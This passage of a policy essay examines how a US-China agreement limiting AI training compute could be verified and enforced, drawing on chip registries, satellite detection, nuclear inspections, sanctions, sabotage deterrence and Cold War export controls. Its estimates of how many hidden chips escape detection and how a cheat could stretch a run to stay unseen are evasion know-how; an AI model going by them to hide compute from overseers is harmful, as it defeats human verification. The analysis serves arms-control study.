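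New chips are the most promising place to start, since a handful of companies make the essential parts. A registry would record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and sale to its final site. The registry could in theory be exact, because each chip is a separate object that can have its own serial number, like a nuclear fuel assembly and unlike uranium gas.

Someone still has to confirm that the chips are at the locations listed in the registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, though fairly intrusive to set up. A newer idea is to ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner who has sold them on cannot do. Enforcing export controls would be a useful trial of methods that a treaty might later need.

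Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange signals with the company's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine.

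American lawmakers want location checks on chips to catch smugglers, but Nvidia describes its software as an opt-in service for managing large numbers of chips, so it works only for willing customers. It will come first to the Blackwell generation, leaving out older chips. The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, and Nvidia denies that there are any. A location check designed by America's leading chip company would be a poor basis for a treaty with China unless engineers from both countries could examine it.

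### Finding chips that nobody declared

Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, about 1.1 million belong to unnamed Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large data centres, so governments could presumably do better.

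Satellites can help find data centres that are recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

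Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, but caution that the figure rests on that single test. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, and they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They are more optimistic about monitored sites, where inspectors could ask for the power to be cut if they cannot settle a doubt. But they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is most of the problem for a treaty between rivals.

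### How accurate must the count be?

Suppose an agreement covers one million H100-class chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The other 2% are 20,000 chips. If they run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they perform:

20,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Whether the missing chips matter depends on the threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the missing chips could supply 60 times that much. They could also exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but would reach only 6% of the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold in two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten list, one by Anthony Aguirre and one by Andrea Miotti's group.

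Each chip contributes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so it is simple to calculate how many a cheat would need. Inspectors do not have to look at every chip to notice that some have gone. If a share m of the registered chips is missing and inspectors demand to see n at random, the chance that they hit at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Ban on training above | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Share of one million chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
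|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.03% | 9,300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.3% | 930 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 32% | 8 |

A count that is 98% complete is therefore more than accurate enough for the highest threshold but far too inaccurate for the other two. If the agreement covered all 20.2 million chips in the world, the tolerable error would be another 20 times smaller, or 0.016% for a cap of 10²⁵. A cheat who spread the run over a year would also need only a quarter as many chips.

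Even the strictest standard looks achievable for registered chips, since 9,300 spot checks among a million chips is a modest job for an inspectorate. The checks would have to be frequent, because 20,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days. By the IAEA's reasoning about conversion times, monthly checks would be too infrequent.

Random checks can't find chips that were never registered. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, the size at which satellites start to miss sites, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days but would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷. So governments could probably enforce a high cap with existing methods, while a low cap would depend on spies and informers to find small sites. But a high cap would also allow much more powerful models, since 10²⁷ FLOP is over 300 times the compute needed to train DeepSeek-V3.

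A high cap would also become harder to police over time. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, has not changed since the agency published its first glossary in 1980, because the physics of a bomb stays the same. But if the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling to a third of its previous level every year, a model that once took 320,000 chips for 90 days would take about 12,000 chips for the same time after three years, close to the smallest number that satellites can find.

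Technical experts cannot say how much doubt about compliance a government should accept. A ban on all nuclear tests would have needed inspections, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

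### What counting compute misses

Some dangerous work needs few chips. Researchers can test a better training method on a small cluster, and the improvement then makes every permitted run more productive. Distillation also takes little compute, since someone else has already done the original training. A developer could stay well below a cap and still gain abilities that the cap was meant to prevent.

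Running a model can also do harm without any new training. Someone with a few dozen chips and a copy of a strong model's weights could search for software flaws day and night. Baker and colleagues think that secure chips and network taps might eventually track even small uses of leading models. They expect power meters to miss such uses because of measurement error, but they also think leaks would be unlikely because so few people would be involved. If developers learned to train across thousands of consumer machines, both the chip-based and the external monitoring equipment would fail, because they cover only specialised AI chips.

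A FLOP limit is also only a substitute for a limit on what models can do, and tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable. Nuclear inspectors have a simpler job, since they can learn most of what they need to know from how enriched the uranium is.

The RAND team concludes that no agreement could hold back a particular level of ability for ever. It argues that verification should let governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar abilities spread to everyone. If more time were needed, states could also restrict chip-making and large experiments, at a high cost. This goal is more modest than a halt that might last decades, and it fits the evidence on hidden chips better, because checks on the largest clusters would work well for some years, even if not indefinitely.

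### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The RAND team proposes a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre with two sets of guards, where inspectors could test a model without learning its developer's secrets. The inspectors supply and protect the machines, so the developer cannot rig the tests. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so the inspectors cannot carry anything out. The cluster takes in model weights and code and releases only a short answer, such as "complies" or "does not comply".

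Limiting a check's output to yes-or-no answers protects model weights very well. A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion. The limit protects ideas less well, because someone who has seen a new training method can describe it in a few sentences. Human auditors who look at intermediate results are therefore a greater risk than fixed tests. Once AI auditors are reliable enough for both governments to trust, they might do the same flexible work as human auditors and then have their memories wiped.

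Sensors and taps could hide spying equipment. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on a single open design, and the host could take apart a random sample of the devices. Inspectors could read the logs on site, with an escort, as IAEA inspectors do. Disclosing the locations of data centres should be a smaller obstacle, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

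An article in War on the Rocks is less confident. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch violations, but would also let them infer more secrets from the same power readings and traffic logs. If governments then restricted the data to protect those secrets, more doubt about compliance would remain, and domestic opponents of the treaty would use it to demand stricter inspections. The article's example, a deal in which each side only declares its large training runs in advance, would be easier to accept than a cap, but would still appeal less to a government that expected a lasting advantage from being first.

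### What could start now

Governments could begin some checks as soon as they agreed on them. Whistleblower offices and staff interviews need buildings and legal protection, and intelligence agencies are already at work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as deployable today, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, with surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. A registry could start with the next chips produced, and satellites can already look for the largest undeclared sites.

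Engineers would have to build the network taps, sensors and trusted clusters, then experts would have to try to break them as an adversary would, and then factories would have to produce up to one device per chip. This would probably take several years. Secure chips would take longer, because the new designs would first have to go into the leading products. But the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that secure chips could make up most of it within a year or two of going on sale, though the older chips would still need monitoring.

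A plan published in October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers, mostly American, British and Canadian, would remove the need for much of this monitoring. They propose that, for perhaps ten years, chipmakers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that such chips would restrict the operations that training requires and could accept only approved models.

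Inspectors would then concentrate on a few factories instead of checking what every data centre is computing. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group concede that nobody could detect a small model trained on a single computer, but argue that going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That argument is sound at first, but better algorithms will weaken it, and existing training chips would remain a danger until their owners retired them. Inference chips could also generate data for a hidden training run.

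Verification research has received very little money. The RAND team found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising family of devices, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work. Together these come to less than a tenth of the IAEA's yearly verification budget. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the field as a small group of engineers. In June, according to Free Times, the US government considered the tools too immature to support an international treaty.

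Nuclear verification also started with immature tools. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear plant in a country, and the superpowers let inspectors see their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker recommends that AI verification also start with a limited system, backed by legal powers that governments could extend quickly after a scare. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues explored what the two countries could verify in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, and suggested that verification could widen the range of risks on which they can cooperate.

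## What happens to a state that breaks the agreement?

Better checks help only if governments act on what inspectors find. Someone has to detect the breach, an official body has to confirm it, governments have to agree on a response, and the penalty has to hurt. In the nuclear system, IAEA inspectors report to the agency's 35-nation board, which can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil and colleagues explain. The Council can authorise force or impose sanctions, which each UN member applies under its own law. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure.

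### North Korea: thirteen years to a penalty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked to see the stores in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection.

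Enforcement failed at the Security Council. China, a permanent member that did not want its neighbour to collapse, opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty. A direct deal with the United States in 1994 achieved more. North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 declared that it had left the treaty. The board referred the case to the Council again, and the Council again imposed no sanctions.

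North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. The UN imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the first referral. These became severe after further tests, and by 2017 they banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. By then the country had a weapon that made an invasion very unlikely, so it had little reason to give in. It has carried out six nuclear tests and has around 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

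### Iran's limits, and the party that left

Action against Iran began more slowly. The IAEA board found it in breach in 2005, three years after its secret nuclear work became public, and the first UN sanctions came in December 2006. Russia and China voted for them, and the pressure helped bring about a 2015 deal between Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American group that supports the deal, lists the deal's main limits.

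| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 (a bomb needs about 90%) | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium gas | 300 kg | 15 years |

Before the talks, Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Under the agreed limits, it would have needed at least 12 months. Negotiators chose a year to give other governments time to respond. This estimate covered only declared plants. American officials long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

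Inspectors noticed quickly when Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limit on heavy water in 2016. Iran argued that the limit was only a guideline, but the deal's joint commission ruled that it was binding. In April 2018 Mike Pompeo, the nominee for US Secretary of State, testified that he had seen no evidence of Iranian violations. A month later President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions. His administration objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts, and critics doubted that inspectors could find secret nuclear work.

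The agreement was built to catch Iran cheating, and nobody could penalise the United States, its strongest enforcer, for leaving. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By May 2025 American military intelligence estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce material for a bomb.

### A penalty that no veto could stop

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal foresaw that Russia or China might protect Iran, so they reversed the usual voting rule in the UN Security Council. Under what diplomats called "snapback", the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

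In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the process to restore UN sanctions on Iran. A Security Council resolution to stop it received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*), and the sanctions returned on 28 September. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on uranium enrichment (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

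Snapback kept permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions on Iran, but it couldn't make them enforce those sanctions. China and Russia reject the legitimacy of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, and had effectively blocked its work by September 2026 (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Iran maintains that the Council resolution behind the nuclear deal expired in October 2025, along with every related measure.

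### What inspectors lost when the bombs fell

The IAEA board also pursued a separate complaint, that Iran had not explained uranium traces found at undeclared sites. It found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By then a second war, which began in February 2026, had hit more of the sites. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new sanctions.

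Officials disagree about how long the attacks delayed Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reported that the Pentagon estimated one to two years in July 2025, while Israel's atomic energy commission had said "many years". *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It reported that American agencies thought Iran would have needed nine months to build a weapon before the 2025 strikes and a year afterwards, and that the 2026 fighting did not change that estimate.

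The harm to inspections is clearer. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran could have made bomb material within days, but inspectors regularly visited its enrichment plants and would have seen it doing so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. By November 2026 they could visit only the Bushehr power station. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot say where it is or what condition it is in. The Arms Control Association thinks most of it is probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan and has seen no evidence that Iran is digging it up.

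Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Iran expected them to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that the plant's exact location is still unconfirmed.

Iran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider political settlement. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the agency probably wanted to visit the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026). The remark is self-serving, but an inspector's report on a bombed plant would help anyone planning to bomb it again. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s out of a similar fear.

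### Penalties for breaking an AI agreement

An AI agreement between the United States and China would be harder to enforce than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so neither could expect the Council to punish the other. Any penalties would have to come from a single government or a group of suppliers.

The most obvious penalty is to stop supplying the violator with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals and found controls on AI chip exports in three. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also deny outsiders access to cloud computing. A chip embargo resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, but it does nothing about the chips a violator already has. Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents. In 90 days at 40% of top speed, these could perform 3 × 10²⁷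 FLOP, or 3,000 times the level above which the draft treaty bans training. An embargo would slow a violator over the following years, as other countries' stocks grew and its own aged, but it could not stop a training run that had already begun.

Some proposals would allow chips to be disabled after delivery. Koopmanschap and Barten found remote shut-off switches in four of the eight proposals and licences in three. Under licensing, a chip performs a set amount of work and then stops until the issuer renews its permission. Like snapback, this could make a sanction automatic, because the penalty takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it. It would also not depend on customs officers.

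The difficulty is who would control the licences. If an American body issued them, China would be giving Washington the power to shut down much of the Chinese economy. If each government had to approve the other's licences, either could punish cheating within days, but either could also shut down the other's data centres during a dispute over Taiwan. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead makes punishment too easy to block, because the American and Chinese vetoes would let either government stop a finding against itself.

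### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, assume that rivals will not wait for a treaty. They describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have reason to do so whether or not the state could control a superintelligence, because a controlled one could let its owner dominate them and an uncontrolled one could destroy them. Since every state knows this, none should make the attempt.

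The threat of sabotage could deter even a state that expects a decisive lead, because it might lose that lead. MAIM also requires no signed agreement, inspection body or vote. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers, and that governments should make it more stable. They propose that governments state in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance.

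| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival is close to dominance |
| When it comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How it deters | The attacker suffers unbearable damage | The project fails to deliver its prize |
| If the response is too weak | The attacker still suffers | The rival may win |

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects works as a deterrent only if AI development has a stage that rivals can both observe and interrupt in time. Satellites would not detect a better training method or an AI system that has started to improve its successors. Spies could learn of these, though perhaps late. Estimates of the American lead over China already differ by six months or more.

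Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this is essential to mutual assured destruction (MAD), and that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a project especially threatening if AI systems take over AI research with few people involved. But laboratories are handing over this research gradually, so there will be no single day when the change happens.

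A government therefore has to act on a guess. Suppose it thinks that sabotaging a rival's project has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as being dominated. Sabotage is then worth the risk if the project has more than a 20% chance (10% ÷ 50%) of bringing domination. The government might put that chance at 40%, while the rival, which knows its own project better, puts it at 5%. The government would then see its sabotage as deterrence, but the rival would see it as an unprovoked attack.

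An attack that would only delay a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to work on enrichment in secret. Historians disagree about how much the strike caused this, but it did not end Iraq's interest in a bomb. AI work could recover faster. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a developer that lost two-thirds of its chips could reach the same ability with the rest about a year later. Copies of the model weights could also survive the loss of any one building. Still, a year's delay might be valuable to a rival only six months behind.

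**Escalation.** Covert interference is less likely than an open strike to start a war, but it gives the target a reason to harden its defences. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States struck it, but the United States and China both do, so each would have to consider the risk that the other would treat a strike on its leading AI project as the start of a larger war.

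Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. They think the right stabilising measures would make that impulse safer. This is a strong reply to the view that governments can leave sabotage out of their plans, but a weaker one to Wildeford and MIRI, because governments may well make threats that are too vague to deter and too dangerous to carry out.

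MIRI also recalls a 2023 proposal by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A written limit would give a clearer red line than MAIM does, and inspectors could supply some of the evidence of a violation. The threat would be most credible against a small state outside the agreement. Attacking a nuclear-armed member would carry the same risk of war as MAIM and might also end the inspections, as happened in Iran.

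## Did earlier export-control groups keep technology from rivals?

Refusing to sell a rival the equipment it needs is less likely to start a war than sabotaging its projects. It does not require the rival's consent, but suppliers must agree among themselves, because one country's refusal achieves little if another makes the sale. Western governments formed the first lasting export-control group in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc, and four such groups operate today.

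### How a supplier group works

Members of an export-control group draw up a shared list of goods, described by technical features such as a machine tool's precision or a missile's range. Each member writes the list into its own law, and a company that wants to export a listed item applies to its government for a licence. The groups have no inspectors or courts, so they rely on each country's licensing officers, customs service and prosecutors to enforce the controls. Many listed goods are dual-use (both civilian and military), so officials must judge the buyer as well as the product.

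Members also tell one another when they refuse a licence. If Germany blocks the sale of a machine and Japan does not know, a Japanese company may fill the order, and Germany will have lost the business without stopping the buyer. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a member that wants to allow essentially the same sale must first consult the country that refused it. Refusal notices also alert members to the buyer, who usually tries another country.

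The groups decide by consensus. This makes governments more willing to join, because a majority can't put their exporters' best products on the control list without their agreement. But it also lets any member keep an item off the list when all the others want to control it.

### CoCom and its exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 with the United States and six West European countries, and had 15 members by 1953, including Japan. It had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. At first, US aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under a US law, countries that sold embargoed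 goods could lose their aid, but none did. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods, and its members argued mostly about the industrial list. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 as European governments pressed for more trade. Early on, it even covered typewriters, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

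Officials met in Paris every week to consider requests for exceptions to the embargo, which needed unanimous approval. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and refused 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. It had also made 419 of the requests, largely because American companies led the world in computers. The 3% refusal rate may understate the embargo's effect, since companies presumably seldom applied for sales that had no chance. Still, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. A government could also invoke its national interest and go ahead after a refusal, which happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases out of the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

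### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

CoCom barred the sale to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Each could shape propellers 30 feet across, but the company told Japan's trade ministry that they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the computer controls under a similar false description. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that four more machines followed in 1983 and that all eight went to Leningrad, where the Soviet navy could use them to make smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers.

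The sales may have been discovered only because of a quarrel at a Japanese trading company involved in the deal. By one account, an employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Washington first protested to Tokyo in 1986, according to the chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. Japan repeatedly denied the charge and admitted it only in mid-1987, six years after the first sale and some months after Norway had confirmed its part.

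Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, several times what the company had earned from the machines. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and in 1988 the US Congress passed sanctions against both firms.

Estimates of the military damage from the sale vary enormously. The Pentagon said that undoing it would cost at least $1 billion (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*), and others put the figure as high as $100 billion. An estimate of $30 billion rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet, which the American diplomat Merton calls hyperbolic in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*).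 Soviet submarines had also started to become quieter in the late 1970s, before any of the machines arrived. The sale probably helped make them quieter, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### How much delay, and at what price?

In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), a panel of American experts concluded that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. For semiconductors, the CIA estimated a lag of eight to nine years in 1986. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, as it roughly did, American chips held 16 to 23 times as many transistors as Soviet ones.

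The lag alone does not show that CoCom worked. The CIA judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more. Merton cites a 1975 survey that found 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, many of which stood unused. The panel also suspected that copying outdated Western products kept Soviet engineers behind.

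The best evidence from inside the Soviet system came from a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. His documents showed that between 1976 and 1980 Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents, about half the total. About 70% of the items they obtained were under Western export controls. The share was about the same in the early 1980s, after Western governments had tightened the rules. So the control lists covered what Soviet industry wanted, but Soviet collectors could often get it anyway. The officials who wrote the reports may have exaggerated their success.

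Much of the most valuable material came from spies, whom no licensing system can stop. Other goods arrived through smuggling or legal sales. The West German smuggler Richard Mueller at one point ran more than 75 front companies. In 1983 he tried to send seven VAX computers, useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

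Smuggling a few computers could not replace buying thousands legally. The panel thought that losing a few units of most products would matter little militarily, because Soviet factories could seldom copy products such as dense chips from a sample. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because one machine can make large quantities of other hardware. The Leningrad milling machines belong in that category. CoCom therefore probably delayed the Soviet Union more in goods it needed in bulk than in those where a few machines were enough. The size of the delay is unknown, because nobody can observe how the Soviet economy would have developed without the controls.

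The controls also cost Western exporters money. The National Academies panel estimated that American controls cost the United States $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, rejected this conclusion and said that weaker controls would give Moscow "direct access to our technology" (Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987)). The estimate covers American rules, which went further than CoCom's. For example, a French company needed Washington's permission to resell an American product abroad. According to the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, such rules drove customers to other suppliers and made allies feel distrusted, while few foreign firms obeyed them. Part of the estimated cost therefore came from restrictions that blocked few sales to the Soviet Union.

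### Wassenaar: a list with Russia at the table

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that CoCom's members wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, so they invited Russia to help found a successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed in December 1995, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine and India but not China, and it names no target country.

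No member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can veto another member's sale. A government that refuses to export a sensitive item reports the refusal, and a government that later approves essentially the same sale has up to 60 days to tell the others. Members can block only changes to the list of controlled items, which they revise by consensus once a year.

Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used that veto to block some, but not all, additions to the control list. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says that Russia has consistently blocked additions, but in December 2025 members still agreed on changes covering lasers, cameras and seabed-surveying equipment, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer mattered militarily (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025)). They could not agree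 on controls on newer technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chips. The other members cannot remove Russia, because there is no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's vote.

Like-minded governments have therefore put many of the blocked items into their own laws. France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway added controls during 2024. That September, the United States waived individual licences for exports of up to 24 technologies to countries with equivalent rules. Eleven countries qualified for the waiver on at least some of these technologies, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

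The European Union had a legal problem, because it could add an item to its common list only if its members had accepted an international commitment to control it. In May 2025 the member states confirmed such commitments outside the blocked consensus, and the EU created a new series of entries. Its latest update took effect on 20 November 2026 (National Law Review's *EU export control list update*). The EU already required licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. It now also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they are dense enough:

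performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in mm² ≥ 5.92

A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 needs a licence if its circuits cover 405 square millimetres or less. This test makes it harder to avoid the rules by selling many small chips instead of one large one.

The parallel lists can change faster than Wassenaar's, but fewer countries apply them. Some European governments also worry that a formal new group would look like an alliance against China. *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2026), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no serious attempt to dismantle the older groups, which suggests that governments still value them. Western states have used the groups' lists, which Russia helped write, to choose which goods to deny Russia (SIPRI).

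### Nuclear suppliers and the Indian exception

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using equipment and material that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use (Arms Control Association, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*). The main suppliers, who became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting the next year and in 1978 published guidelines for exports of reactors, fuel and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. The group then did little until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that ordinary industrial goods had helped Iraq come close to building a bomb. In 1992 it added a list of dual-use goods, including machine tools and lasers (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*). It also required buyers of reactors and fuel to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities,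 not only the imported plant.

That condition gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty commercial force because it barred members from selling reactors to any state that refused full inspection. It had gaps from the start. Russia and China kept honouring older contracts with India and Pakistan, and Russia sold India fuel on safety grounds (NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

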